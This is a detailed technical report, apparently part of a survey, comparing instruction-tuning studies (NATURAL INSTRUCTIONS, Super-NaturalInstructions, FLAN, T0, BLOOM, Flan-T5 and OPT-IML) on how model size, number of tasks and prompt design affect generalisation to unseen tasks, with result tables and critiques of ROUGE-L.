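To test whether more training tasks would help, Mishra and colleagues fixed one test task from each category and trained BART on random samples of 5, 15, 37 or 55 of the others. They ran each sample size five times and averaged the results. Scores on the unseen tasks improved as the number of training tasks grew when BART was given instructions, but extra tasks made no tangible difference without them. They concluded that a larger benchmark might produce better instruction-following models.

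A larger sample of training tasks contains a greater variety of instructions and also more tasks that resemble the test tasks, so the improvement could come from either or both. A random sample of 5 includes about one question-generation task on average, while the full set of 55 includes 12. The only other verification task is in about one in eleven samples of 5 and in the full set. Without instructions, performance stayed flat with more tasks, so practice on similar tasks was not enough by itself. BART needed some indication of which of its learned tasks to do, and an instruction could provide that even if the model used little of its detail.

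### What the errors looked like

Mishra and colleagues sampled 30 wrong outputs from each of three tasks and sorted them by type. For writing questions from QASC facts, the two models failed in different ways:

| Error | BART | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical or vague question | 47% | 4% |
| Invalid question that does not follow the instruction | 8% | 14% |
| Yes/no question | 4% | 12% |
| Copy of the fact or part of it | 3% | 8% |
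| Question without an answer | 3% | 4% |
| Explanation added after the question | 0% | 6% |
| Generic question unrelated to the fact | 0% | 6% |
| Candidate answers in the output | 0% | 4% |

(The percentages are only a rough guide. Some, such as 4% and 8%, do not correspond to a whole number of errors out of 30, and BART's column adds up to just 65%.)

BART usually produced a question, but often one that made little sense. Given a fact about graduations, the marks used for measuring the volume of substances, it wrote "How many substances are there in volume?" One might expect this from a small model trained on many other question-generation tasks. GPT-3's questions were rarely nonsense, but it ignored the instruction or added unrequested text more often than BART did.

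*Reframing Instructional Prompts to GPTk's Language* reports a similar failure by GPT-3 on the event-duration task. The input sentence said that the company Ratners made about 30% of its profit in the United States, and GPT-3 generated a question about how much of the profit came from there. The question is fluent but breaks both of the task's main rules, because it is not about duration and the sentence already contains the answer. The researchers found that numbers in the input could distract GPT-3 from the instruction.

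ROUGE-L can give such errors high scores. One of the QASC facts was that a lack of saliva hinders the breakdown of food into components the body can absorb. BART turned this into a yes/no question about whether saliva hinders the breakdown, reversing the meaning by leaving out the lack. If the reference question asked what hinders the breakdown and otherwise kept the fact's wording, BART's output would share 12 words with it in order and score 89, raising the average almost as much as a correct question would.

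## Super-NaturalInstructions: 1,616 tasks and twelve held-out categories

BART may score low on held-out categories because small models cannot learn to follow unfamiliar instructions, or only because about 50 training tasks are too few. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built *Super-NaturalInstructions*, a benchmark with 26 times as many tasks, and used it to train five sizes of T5, from T5-small to the 11-billion-parameter version.

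### How 88 contributors built it

Wang and colleagues asked the public for tasks because editing every instruction themselves, as Mishra and colleagues had done, was too slow for a benchmark of this size. The 88 contributors, who included students on a course at Arizona State University, submitted tasks through the code-sharing site GitHub. Some tasks came from existing datasets and some from the intermediate steps of crowdsourcing projects. Others were synthetic, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. The benchmark covers 76 categories and 55 languages, with about 5 million instances.

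The instructions have a simpler schema than in 2021. Each one has a definition and positive and negative examples, and every example comes with a short explanation. The warnings and "things to avoid" are now part of the definition, and the title and prompt are gone. On average, an instruction has a 57-word definition, 2.8 positive examples and 2.4 negative ones. Contributors reused the original crowdworker instructions where these existed and wrote the rest themselves. So the claim Mishra and colleagues stressed, that the instructions came before the data, no longer holds for the whole benchmark.

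Each submission went through an automatic check and then to one or two other contributors, who typically asked for four to six rounds of changes. For the English tasks, three crowdworkers also commented on the instructions. They did not do the tasks, so this check was weaker than the one in 2021.

Some mistakes remained. In one task, the model has to say whether one sentence follows from another. A negative example mentions damage at an oil company's refinery that handles 250,000 barrels a day. According to the explanation, it follows that the company produces 250,000 barrels a day, but that may be false, because the company could own other refineries.

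### A fixed split by category and dataset

Wang and colleagues chose 12 categories by hand and reserved all 154 of their tasks for testing, 119 in English and 35 in other languages. To keep evaluation efficient, they used at most 100 instances of each task and balanced the labels where possible, according to *Evaluation Setup of Natural Instruction V2*.

Super-NaturalInstructions also removed every training task that shares a source dataset with a test task, which left 757 training tasks for the English track. The benchmark has 1,040 English tasks, so the rule evidently removed about 160, in addition to the tasks held out for testing. Unlike any of the 2021 splits, this one holds out both a category and its source datasets.

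The rule also excludes the task of writing questions about event duration. This task comes from MC-TACO, as does one of the test tasks, so it cannot be used for training. It is not in the test set either, because question generation is not a test category. Tasks from QASC, MultiRC and Winogrande are also excluded from training because these datasets supply test tasks.

The table lists the 12 categories and the number of English test tasks in each. The last column gives training categories that seem, from their names, to involve similar skills.

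| Held-out category | English test tasks | Related training categories |
|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment | 24 | Fact verification, text matching |
| Title generation | 18 | Summarisation |
| Coreference resolution | 14 | Fill in the blank, commonsense classification |
| Answerability classification | 13 | Question answering, answer verification |
| Question rewriting | 11 | Question generation, paraphrasing |
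| Data to text | 9 | Sentence composition |
| Word analogy | 8 | Word semantics, word relation classification |
| Cause-effect classification | 7 | Commonsense classification, discourse relation classification |
| Dialogue act recognition | 7 | Intent identification, dialogue state tracking |
| Keyword tagging | 5 | Information extraction, named entity recognition |
| Overlap extraction | 2 | Information extraction |
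| Grammar error correction | 1 | Grammar error detection |

A typical classification task comes from the cause-effect category. Given two statements, the model must label the second as the cause or the effect of the first. In the positive example, the input is "The women met for coffee. They wanted to catch up with each other." The output is "cause".

In one generation task, a data-to-text task, the model turns a list of facts about a restaurant into a sentence. For the name "Aromi", the type "restaurant", the food "English" and the area "city centre", the sample output is "Aromi is an English restaurant in the city centre."

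Several of the held-out categories resemble training categories. The Allen Institute for AI's *tk-instruct-11b-def*, the description published with the largest model, lists question answering, summarisation and grammar error detection among the training categories. Title generation is close to summarisation because a title is a very short summary, so a model that has learned to summarise mainly has to write less. Answerability classification is close to question answering, but the model must say whether a passage contains the answer to a question, and it would fail if it gave the answer, as it learned to do in training.

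Textual entailment is the held-out category most obviously related to the training tasks. Unlike Wei and colleagues, Wang and colleagues kept paraphrasing in training, along with text matching and fact verification. Fact verification, which checks a claim against evidence, is nearly the same problem as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Data to text and word analogy look more distant from the training tasks. Wang and colleagues did not retrain a model without the related categories, so their experiment does not measure how much those categories contributed.

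Of the 35 tasks in the track for other languages, 30 are cause-effect classification, so the results are mostly evidence about one category in many languages. Copying a sample answer scores 50.3, and InstructGPT (a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions) scores just 52.8. A multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 1,271 tasks, reached 66.1.

### Tk-Instruct against the other models

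Tk-Instruct is the name for the T5 models that Wang and colleagues trained on the benchmark. By default its input has the definition, two positive examples and then the instance. The other models received the same input, and the scores are ROUGE-L averages over the 119 English test tasks:

| System | Parameters | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the input | – | 14.2 |
| Copying the output of a positive example | – | 28.5 |
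| T5, untuned | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3, untuned | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 3 billion | 54.3 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| Supervised ceiling (T5) | 11 billion | 74.3 |

For the ceiling, Wang and colleagues trained T5 on 1,000 labelled instances of each test task. Instruction tuning closed most of the gap between the untuned model and this ceiling:

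$$\frac{62.0 - 30.2}{74.3 - 30.2} = \frac{31.8}{44.1} \approx 72\%$$

The 72% depends heavily on a weak starting point. T5 was pretrained to fill gaps in text, so Wang and colleagues tested an untuned version that had some extra training in continuing a text. Even so, it barely beat copying the output of an example. Copying an example output in the six categories with short, fixed answers, and the input in the other six, would have easily beaten the untuned model, scoring about 36 going by the category averages. Some of the 32-point gain must therefore come from learning to give an answer of the right form, which GPT-3 could often do without tuning.

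The largest model is also just above the size range of interest here. The 3-billion-parameter model closes 55% of the gap between the same two endpoints. The largest model's score of 62.0 is a little uncertain. The project's code page, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Tk-Instruct* (2022), lists 60.07 for the 11-billion-parameter model, with a note that its numbers may differ from the paper's because of resampled instances and a new scoring script. With that score, the model closes 68% of the gap.

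The comparisons with other instruction-tuned models need some care too. T0 is a T5 model that Sanh and colleagues trained on PromptSource prompts. Wang and colleagues suspect it did badly because those prompts look very different from their own instructions. Sanh and colleagues had also tested T0 on classification by ranking the possible answers, whereas here it had to write the answer. OpenAI has not released InstructGPT's training data, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the test tasks were unseen. Wang and colleagues also ran InstructGPT on only 20 instances per task to save money.

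### Results by category

The averages conceal large differences between categories. In the next table, "copying" means whichever of the two copying methods did better in that category.

| Category | Copying | InstructGPT | Tk-Instruct 11B | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar error correction | 87 | 86 | 88 | 88 |
| Cause-effect classification | 50 | 62 | 75 | 79 |
| Dialogue act recognition | 41 | 63 | 73 | 86 |
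| Question rewriting | 63 | 65 | 70 | 73 |
| Answerability classification | 53 | 57 | 70 | 80 |
| Keyword tagging | 16 | 57 | 67 | 75 |
| Coreference resolution | 25 | 50 | 66 | 86 |
| Textual entailment | 43 | 49 | 65 | 76 |
| Overlap extraction | 24 | 44 | 60 | 84 |
| Word analogy | 15 | 50 | 55 | 100 |
| Data to text | 38 | 47 | 53 | 58 |
| Title generation | 9 | 38 | 40 | 46 |

Tk-Instruct scores highest on grammar correction, but this is its least impressive result, because copying the input sentence unchanged scores only one point less. It scores lowest on writing titles, where it is still 31 points above copying the input and only 6 below the ceiling. The ceiling is low because a document can have many good titles.

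The model closed about two-thirds of the distance between copying and the ceiling on both answerability and textual entailment, no better than on coreference resolution. If similarity to the training tasks explained most of the results, it should have done especially well on the first two. It closed the smallest share, just under half, on word analogy, though that may have more to do with the ceiling than with the model. All eight word-analogy tasks come from one dataset, with items such as "cut: knife. wash:?", and a supervised model that scores 100 has probably seen many of the same answers in training.

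The textual entailment and title generation categories supply 42 of the 119 tasks, so they strongly influence the overall mean, while grammar correction has almost no effect on it.

Performance varies just as much within categories. Wang and colleagues ranked the 119 tasks by how far the 3-billion-parameter model beat the better copying method. Ten of the bottom 17 are textual entailment tasks. Four tasks use MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, yet two of them rank in the bottom 16 and the other two in the top 24. The model evidently handled some instructions much better than others, even with similar material.

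In overlap extraction, finding shared phrases in three sentences ranks fourth from the bottom, while finding overlapping words in QASC material ranks 17th from the top. In 2021, the QASC task was in the verification category, where instructions did not help BART. The later result is much more encouraging, but it comes from a model about 20 times larger and trained on a different set of tasks.

### Definitions and examples

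To find out which parts of the instruction matter, Wang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model several times with different inputs and tested each version on the same kind of input it had trained on:

| Parts of the instruction | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Task name only | 21.2 |
| Definition | 45.0 |
| 1 positive example | 43.9 |
| 2 positive examples | 49.3 |
| Definition and 1 positive example | 52.4 |
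| Definition and 2 positive examples | 54.3 |
| Definition, 2 positive and 2 negative examples | 54.3 |
| The same, with explanations | 52.6 |
| Definition and 4 positive examples | 53.5 |

The model scores 24 points higher with the definition alone than with the task name, and adding the definition to two examples still raises its score by 5 points. For BART on question generation, adding the definition to the examples did not improve the score. However, the definitions of classification tasks usually list the permitted labels, and that alone could account for much of their benefit.

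The headline scores all come from prompts that include two solved examples. The 3-billion-parameter model scores about 9 points lower when the prompt contains only the task definition, which is closer to what people usually mean by following an instruction.

Wang and colleagues also tested models on inputs that differed from the ones in training. A model trained with two examples and no definitions scored 22.4 when given only a definition, hardly more than a model with only the task name. Definitions therefore helped little unless the model had trained on them. A model trained on definitions alone scored 36.4 with two examples and no definition. The model trained on both was the most flexible, scoring 42.1 with only a definition and 49.0 with only two examples.

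These numbers are some of the best evidence in the paper that training taught the model to use instructions, because the test definitions come from categories it had never trained on. However, the Allen Institute for AI says that rewording an instruction can produce a very different output, and that the models may fail completely on some tasks.

Negative examples made no difference here, although they had lowered GPT-3's score by 20 points on the 2021 benchmark. Explanations lowered the score slightly. Wang and colleagues chose the definition and two positive examples as their default partly because this input did best on the test tasks. The benchmark has no official validation set, and according to the project's notes, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, it was unclear what a meaningful one would be. Choosing the input this way may inflate the results a little, but the best few inputs score within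 two points of each other.

### More tasks, more instances and larger models

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the number of training tasks on the 3-billion-parameter model, with random samples from the 757. The score rose from 43.7 with the smallest sample to 48.4 with 128 tasks and 54.3 with all of them. Growth was roughly log-linear, which means that each doubling of the number of tasks adds about the same number of points. Between 128 and 757 tasks, a doubling was worth

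$$\frac{54.3 - 48.4}{\log_2(757/128)} = \frac{5.9}{2.56} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

At that rate, the model would need about 300,000 tasks to reach the supervised ceiling, though nobody has tested whether the trend continues that far. As in 2021, the trend could come from greater variety or from more tasks that resemble the test tasks.

The score rose from 48.5 to 54.7 as the number of training instances per task increased, but it levelled off at about 64 instances and was about a point lower with more. A benchmark with 5 million instances is therefore far larger than it needs to be for training models to generalise to unseen tasks. Wang and colleagues warn that more instances could make the model overfit to the training tasks.

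Model size had a stronger effect. All the models in the next table trained on the 757 tasks:

| Starting model | Approximate parameters | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 60 million | 40.1 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 42.1 |
| T5-large | 770 million | 48.0 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 54.3 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 62.0 |

Wang and colleagues also describe this growth as log-linear, but the fit is loose. Each step in the table multiplies the size by nearly four, yet the first step adds 2 points and the later ones add 6 to 8.

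T5-large trained on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, almost the same as the 3-billion-parameter model, about four times its size, trained on 128 tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that more varied training tasks can substitute for a larger model.

The two smallest models are the most relevant to BART-base, which falls between them in size. Both score about 10 points or more above the untuned 11-billion-parameter T5, but only 4 to 6 points above the 36 that the mixed copying strategy would achieve, and below the 45.0 of untuned GPT-3. A much larger set of training tasks does not seem to have been enough for models of this size. The results are better for T5-large and better still for the 3-billion-parameter model.

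In the size experiment, Wang and colleagues tested an untuned T5 only at 11 billion parameters, so the table shows how well tuned models of each size perform, but not how much tuning changed the smaller models' performance. This gap matters because Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made their smaller models worse on unseen tasks.

### How far to trust ROUGE-L

All these results use ROUGE-L, so Wang and colleagues compared it with human judgement. Crowdworkers saw a system's output next to the reference answer and either chose the one they preferred or called a tie. The system got credit for a win or a tie. Crowdworkers judged each system on 600 instances, 10 from each of 60 tasks.

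| System | Human rating | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the input | 15.2 | 14.2 |
| T0 | 40.0 | 32.3 |
| Tk-Instruct 3B | 64.1 | 54.3 |
| InstructGPT | 64.6 | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct 11B | 76.9 | 62.0 |

The correlation between the two columns is very high, at 0.998, but it is based on five averages that are mostly far apart. Almost any sensible measure would rank copying last and the 11-billion-parameter model first. Of the two systems that are close together, Tk-Instruct scores 2 points higher on ROUGE-L, but the human raters scored them equally. The ratings confirm that the largest Tk-Instruct is clearly better than InstructGPT on these tasks, but they cannot show that ROUGE-L is reliable for a single category or a single output.

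Wang and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with accuracy in six classification categories and found a correlation of 0.970, as one would expect with one-word answers. The two measures differ partly because the benchmark includes some generation tasks in these categories.

ROUGE-L is least reliable when a good answer can take many forms. In the restaurant example, "The city centre has an English restaurant called Aromi" contains every fact but would score only 33, because just three of its words appear in the same order in the reference. Copying the input scores an average of 38 across the data-to-text tasks.

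ROUGE-L also fails when the right answer is close to the input, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In one question-rewriting task, the model must remove a speaker's false start from a question. The input is "Why was uh where was the Rhine regulated with an upper canal?" and the correct output starts at "where". An unchanged copy would score 86, and a question that wrongly kept "why" instead of "where" would score 89. On the 12 question-rewriting and grammar tasks, a model that does the task can therefore score only a few points above one that copies the input, and a worse answer can outscore a better one.

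## Model size: why FLAN found harm to small models and others found gains

Wang, Mishra and colleagues tuned T5 models of five sizes on Super-NaturalInstructions to produce Tk-Instruct, but compared only the largest with an untuned model. Wei and colleagues, who named their tuned model FLAN, had already compared tuned and untuned models at five sizes in 2021. Instruction tuning lowered the scores of every model they tested with 8 billion parameters or fewer on held-out categories. BART-base and all but the largest Tk-Instruct model are also in this size range.

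### The FLAN size test

Wei and colleagues built FLAN's data from 62 existing datasets, which they sorted into 12 clusters such as translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis. They wrote ten templates describing the task for each dataset. Up to three of these reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review is positive. FLAN's instructions were typically a single sentence, much shorter than those in NATURAL INSTRUCTIONS.

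For the size test, the researchers held out natural language inference, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering (factual questions with no text to consult). They also excluded paraphrasing and reading comprehension with common sense from training because they considered these clusters too similar to the held-out ones. They trained on the remaining seven clusters, which contained about 40 tasks. The models had 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Tuning substantially improved the average held-out score of the two largest models and reduced that of the other three.

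Even at 137 billion parameters, the effect varied a lot between datasets. These scores are from the main experiment, which tuned a separate model for each held-out cluster:

| Dataset | Held-out cluster | Untuned, zero-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | Language inference | 39.6 | 47.7 |
| RTE | Language inference | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | Closed-book questions | 42.0 | 61.7 |
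| TriviaQA | Closed-book questions | 18.4 | 55.0 |
| StoryCloze | Commonsense reasoning | 79.5 | 92.2 |
| HellaSwag | Commonsense reasoning | 57.0 | 56.4 |

The HellaSwag task is to choose the best continuation of a passage, which is close to what a language model does in pretraining. FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks, and Wei and colleagues concluded that instructions are largely redundant when a task already resembles pretraining. The average in the size test therefore includes some tasks on which tuning could do little to help a model of any size.

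### Do 40 tasks fill a small model?

Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity and leave it worse at new tasks. A large model would also use some capacity on the training tasks, but would have enough left to learn how to follow instructions in general. They presented this as a possible explanation and did not test it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, repeats both the result and the explanation.

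If the explanation is right, adding more training tasks should hurt small models first. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) came close to testing this in *The Flan Collection*. They tuned five sizes of T5 on random subsets of a much larger collection, from 8 tasks to more than 1,800, and scored them on MMLU, a held-out set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Only T5-Small, the smallest, did best with fewer than all the tasks. T5-Base, with about 220 million parameters, was still improving at the largest number of tasks. If 1,800 tasks do not use up the capacity of a model that size, 40 seem unlikely to use up the capacity of one with 8 billion parameters, about 36 times as many.

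In the same experiment, limited capacity did seem to hurt performance on the training tasks. Scores on these tasks peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell, and the larger models peaked later and lost less. Training on more tasks may therefore make a small model worse at the tasks it was trained on without making it worse at new ones.

MMLU is an easier test of generalisation than FLAN's held-out clusters, because every training subset included other question-answering datasets. The experiment also used only T5, whose design differs from FLAN's. The results make the simple form of the capacity explanation unlikely, but another version could still hold for other models.

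### Gains in other small models

The results for BART-base and Tk-Instruct contradict FLAN less directly than they seem to. Neither BART-base nor the smaller Tk-Instruct models have an untuned baseline. For BART-base, Mishra and colleagues only compared versions tuned with and without instructions. BART-base and Tk-Instruct also usually received solved examples in their input, whereas FLAN's size test was zero-shot. Wei and colleagues themselves described the BART result as few-shot.

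T0 is a better comparison. Sanh and colleagues tuned T5 at 3 billion and 11 billion parameters and held out four categories: language inference, sentence completion, coreference resolution and word sense disambiguation. The scores below are accuracies, averaged over all the prompts for a dataset:

| Held-out dataset | Guessing | Untuned T5, 11B | T0, 3B | T0, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | 50 | 48 | 84 | 92 |
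| COPA | 50 | 55 | 72 | 90 |
| RTE | 50 | 53 | 65 | 81 |
| CB | 33 | 34 | 45 | 70 |
| WSC | 50 | 54 | 65 | 61 |
| Winogrande | 50 | 51 | 51 | 60 |
| WiC | 50 | 50 | 51 | 57 |
| ANLI (mean of three rounds) | 33 | 33 | 33 | 41 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 27 | 27 | 34 |
| Mean of all 11 | 42 | 43 | 51 | 61 |

The 3-billion-parameter T0 scored 8 points higher on average than an untuned model almost four times its size, but the gain was very uneven across datasets. On six of the 11 datasets, counting the three rounds of ANLI separately, it did no better than the untuned model and hardly better than guessing. StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, accounts for about two-fifths of the total gain.

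Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested smaller models in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*. They tuned BLOOM, a family of multilingual models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters, and held out language inference, coreference resolution and sentence completion. Tuning improved the average score even at 560 million parameters, and the gap between tuned and untuned models widened as size increased. These results support FLAN's finding that large models gain more, but not its finding that small models lose.

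Flan-T5, the version of T5 tuned on the larger Flan collection, comes in sizes from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. Longpre and colleagues report that the 3-billion-parameter model scored 50% on MMLU without examples, where guessing would score 25%. *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that Flan-T5's performance on four other datasets rose from the Small to the Large model, then varied at larger sizes. Without untuned models of the same sizes for comparison, though, the rise could be due to larger models performing better even without tuning.

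### The training tasks

The number of training tasks cannot explain why the 3-billion-parameter T0 gained from instruction tuning while an 8-billion-parameter FLAN got worse, because T0 trained on just 39 datasets and FLAN's small models on about 40 tasks. It might help explain the difference between FLAN and Flan-T5, which trained on more than 1,800 tasks.

Sanh and colleagues suspected that the variety of their prompts was important. For example, one prompt for spotting duplicate questions is written as if by a website administrator who wants to know whether to merge two posts. They tested part of this idea by tuning the 11-billion-parameter model with a single prompt per dataset. It averaged 56 on the 11 held-out datasets, compared with 43 for the untuned model and 61 for the full T0, which had about eight prompts per dataset. Almost three-quarters of the gain therefore came without varied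 wording within a dataset. A smaller model might depend more on that variety, but they did not run the test at 3 billion parameters.

Longpre and colleagues put FLAN's data into a different model. They tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5 on several collections and compared the results on MMLU, again without examples:

| Training collection | MMLU |
|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 35.6 |
| Original FLAN data (2021) | 41.4 |
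| Extended version of T0's prompts | 46.1 |
| Flan 2022, which combines all three with further data | 50.3 |

The original FLAN data beat Super-NaturalInstructions despite having far fewer tasks, perhaps because its prompts look more like MMLU's. Reversed tasks made a big difference as well: without them, the score for Flan 2022 fell from 50.3 to 41.7. The choice of data clearly affects how much a small model gains. But a 3-billion-parameter model tuned on FLAN's own data still scored well above guessing on new exam questions, so the data alone are unlikely to be what harmed FLAN's smaller models. (This test held out no clusters, which makes it easier than the original.)

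The amount of tuning also differed. Wei and colleagues ran 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens. BLOOM's tuning used 13 billion, more than 50 times as many. None of these experiments isolates the effect of this difference on small models.

### Encoder-decoder and decoder-only models

FLAN is a decoder-only model, with no separate encoder, and learned in pretraining to predict each next word from the words before it. T5 has an encoder and learned to fill gaps in text. Sanh and colleagues named these differences as the other likely reason for the conflict, and researchers have tested this explanation directly.

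Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, pretrained models of three designs on the same text and tuned them on T0's training data. A causal decoder processes each word using only the earlier ones. A non-causal decoder can use the whole input, as an encoder does. The next table gives average accuracy on T0's 11 held-out datasets. The scores are from an early stage of the experiment, after 42 billion tokens of pretraining, because the paper reports both tuned and untuned scores there for all three designs. These models were trained to fill gaps in text, then briefly trained to continue it.

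| Design | Parameters | Untuned | Tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder | 4.8 billion | 43.9 | 46.7 | 2.8 |
| Non-causal decoder | 4.8 billion | 40.8 | 48.0 | 7.2 |
| Encoder-decoder | 11 billion | 39.1 | 52.6 | 13.5 |

Guessing would score about 42. The encoder-decoder gained most, but it also has more than twice as many parameters, because the researchers matched the designs by compute, not size. The non-causal decoder is the same size as the causal one but gained more than twice as much. Using the whole input at once seems to help a model benefit from instruction tuning.

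A causal decoder pretrained only on next-word prediction, as FLAN was, did better than the one in the table. It scored 49.9 after 84 billion tokens of pretraining followed by tuning, while an untuned version with twice as much pretraining scored 42.4. So a decoder-only model with 4.8 billion parameters, between FLAN's 2 billion and 8 billion, gained about 7 points on held-out categories. BLOOM, also decoder-only, gained at sizes down to 560 million parameters. Model design therefore helps explain how much a model gains from tuning, but not why FLAN's smaller models got worse.

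### Learning the form of the answer

Tuning can raise a score by teaching a model to answer in the expected form, which is a large part of what ROUGE-L rewards on the NATURAL INSTRUCTIONS benchmarks. Tuning could raise scores less in this way in T0's tests, because Sanh and colleagues had the model rank a fixed set of answers, so it could not lose marks for long answers or unlisted labels. Wang, Roberts and colleagues used the same method for multiple-choice tasks, as did Muennighoff and colleagues, so the gains in those experiments must come from something more than learning to write short answers.

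For FLAN, the form of the answer matters most in closed-book question answering. On TriviaQA, the untuned 137-billion-parameter model scored 18.4 without examples and 55.1 with ten, while FLAN scored 55.0 without examples. The untuned model evidently already contained the knowledge, and either ten examples or instruction tuning was enough to make it answer in the right form.

This could help explain why the effect of tuning depended on size. A small model stores fewer trivia answers, so it has less to gain from learning to give them. If tuning also did some damage at every size, the benefit could outweigh the damage only in the large models. That would fit FLAN's results even if the training tasks did not fill the model's capacity. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would have required scoring the small untuned models with examples.

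### What each untuned model had to do

The four research groups also differed in how they prompted their untuned models. Wei and colleagues considered FLAN's untuned model unsuited to instructions, so in their main experiment they gave it the prompts that Brown and colleagues had developed for GPT-3, which often present a task as text to continue. The untuned T5 and BLOOM models received the same kind of instructions as the tuned ones.

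The choice of prompts can determine whether an untuned model appears to have any ability. With T0's prompts, the untuned 4.8-billion-parameter decoder of Wang, Roberts and colleagues scored 42.4, barely above guessing. On a second benchmark, with GPT-3's prompts, it scored 44.2, where guessing would give about 33. The second benchmark has many additional datasets, but GPT-3's prompts also did better on the datasets the two share, especially for untuned decoder-only models. Sanh and colleagues found the same problem with GPT-3, which scored 59 on RTE, a language-inference dataset, with its published prompt and a median of 53 with nine others. Guessing gives 50 on RTE.

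Tuning can hardly lower the score of an untuned model that does no better than guessing. If FLAN's size test used the same prompts as its main experiment, its small untuned models scored higher than that, and the tuned ones had to match those scores while following instructions. Instructions can lower scores considerably. The 11-billion-parameter version of T0 scored 34 on HellaSwag with instructions and 58 when Sanh and colleagues removed them.

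The opposing results may therefore both be right. Tuning could teach a small model to respond to instructions it previously couldn't use, yet leave it scoring lower than it did before tuning, when the task was presented as text to continue. This explanation fits the evidence best, but researchers have only partly tested it. A proper test would score a decoder-only model of 8 billion parameters or fewer before and after tuning, using both kinds of prompt on the same held-out categories.

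Wang, Roberts and colleagues came closest to this, and their result only partly supports the explanation. On the benchmark with GPT-3's prompts, tuning raised the causal decoder's score from 42.4 to 49.0, even though the baseline was already well above guessing. But three of the benchmark's datasets were in the training data, and many others involve multiple-choice questions, a category the model had trained on. The gain on held-out categories alone could be much smaller.

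T0 and FLAN also differ in what they held out, because only T0 trained on paraphrase datasets before being tested on language inference. Sanh and colleagues defended keeping these datasets. One of them looked through two of the inference datasets and found almost no cases where one sentence both followed from another and was a valid paraphrase of it. They also cited earlier work in which training on paraphrases first made a model worse at RTE. Their reasons are plausible, but T0's gains on language inference still come from a slightly easier test than FLAN's.

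### Small models in 2025

FLAN's result is now five years old, and the models in these experiments are mainly of historical interest. The largest recent comparison of small models before and after tuning comes from Google DeepMind. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, pretrained both designs at five sizes on up to 1.6 trillion tokens, and tuned them on the Flan collection of more than 1,800 tasks. The scores are averages over 13 benchmarks:

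| Parameters | Decoder-only, untuned, no examples | Decoder-only, untuned, with examples | Decoder-only, tuned, no examples | Encoder-decoder, untuned, with examples | Encoder-decoder, tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 21 | 26 | 30 | 27 | 31 |
| 1 billion | 24 | 33 | 44 | 28 | 49 |
| 2 billion | 26 | 35 | 54 | 31 | 50 |
| 4 billion | 28 | 39 | 55 | 30 | 56 |
| 8 billion | 31 | 43 | 58 | 35 | 60 |

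Tuning raised the average at every size, including sizes where FLAN got worse. The column for untuned models with examples is the fairer baseline, since the examples show them what kind of answer to give. Against that baseline, the smallest models gained only 4 or 5 points, while the 1-billion-parameter models gained 11 and 21.

However, these gains are not on held-out categories. The benchmarks include RTE and ANLI, which are also in the Flan training data, as well as MMLU and other tests that are not. Zhang and colleagues also report the best result they obtained for each tuned model, which slightly inflates the tuned scores. The results are good evidence that instruction tuning helps small models overall, but weaker evidence that it helps them with unfamiliar tasks.

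*Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models* (2025) tests models on unseen tasks. Statement-tuning rewrites each possible answer as a statement and trains a model to judge whether it is true. mDeBERTa, with only 276 million parameters, scored about 6 points higher on multilingual language inference than Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, which the researchers had instruction-tuned on the same data. A model of this size can generalise well to an unseen task when it only has to choose between statements. This is further evidence against a simple lack of capacity, but it doesn't test instruction following in general, because an encoder of this kind cannot write a title or a question. The comparison is also with other tuned models, not with mDeBERTa before tuning.

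Results are less encouraging for models with very little pretraining. *CLASS-IT* (2025) describes instruction tuning of "BabyLMs", small models trained on roughly as much language as a child encounters. Tuning helped somewhat when the models were then trained further on a specific task, but the benefit was less apparent in zero-shot use. The researchers suggest that tuning may change such a small model so much that it loses some of its general command of language, an idea similar to the one Wei and colleagues proposed. However, the zero-shot tests covered grammar and factual knowledge, not the ability to follow new instructions.

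## OPT-IML: new categories compared with new tasks from familiar categories

Measuring how much harder a new category is than a new task from a familiar category requires scores on both. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested one model on both in *OPT-IML*. Their main experiments used a model with 30 billion parameters, about three times this report's upper limit for a smaller model, but they also tuned a version with 1.3 billion. Both started from OPT, a family of decoder-only models from Meta.

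### Three levels of novelty

OPT-IML combines eight collections, including Super-NaturalInstructions, PromptSource and FLAN, into a benchmark of 1,991 tasks. It sorts the tasks into more than 100 categories, mostly following Super-NaturalInstructions. It leaves out the reversed prompts in FLAN and PromptSource, because a question-answering dataset no longer belongs under question answering when the prompt asks the model to write a question.

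To compare ways of training, they used 35 validation tasks and the MMLU exam questions, at three levels:

| Level | What the model trained on | Test categories |
|---|---|---|
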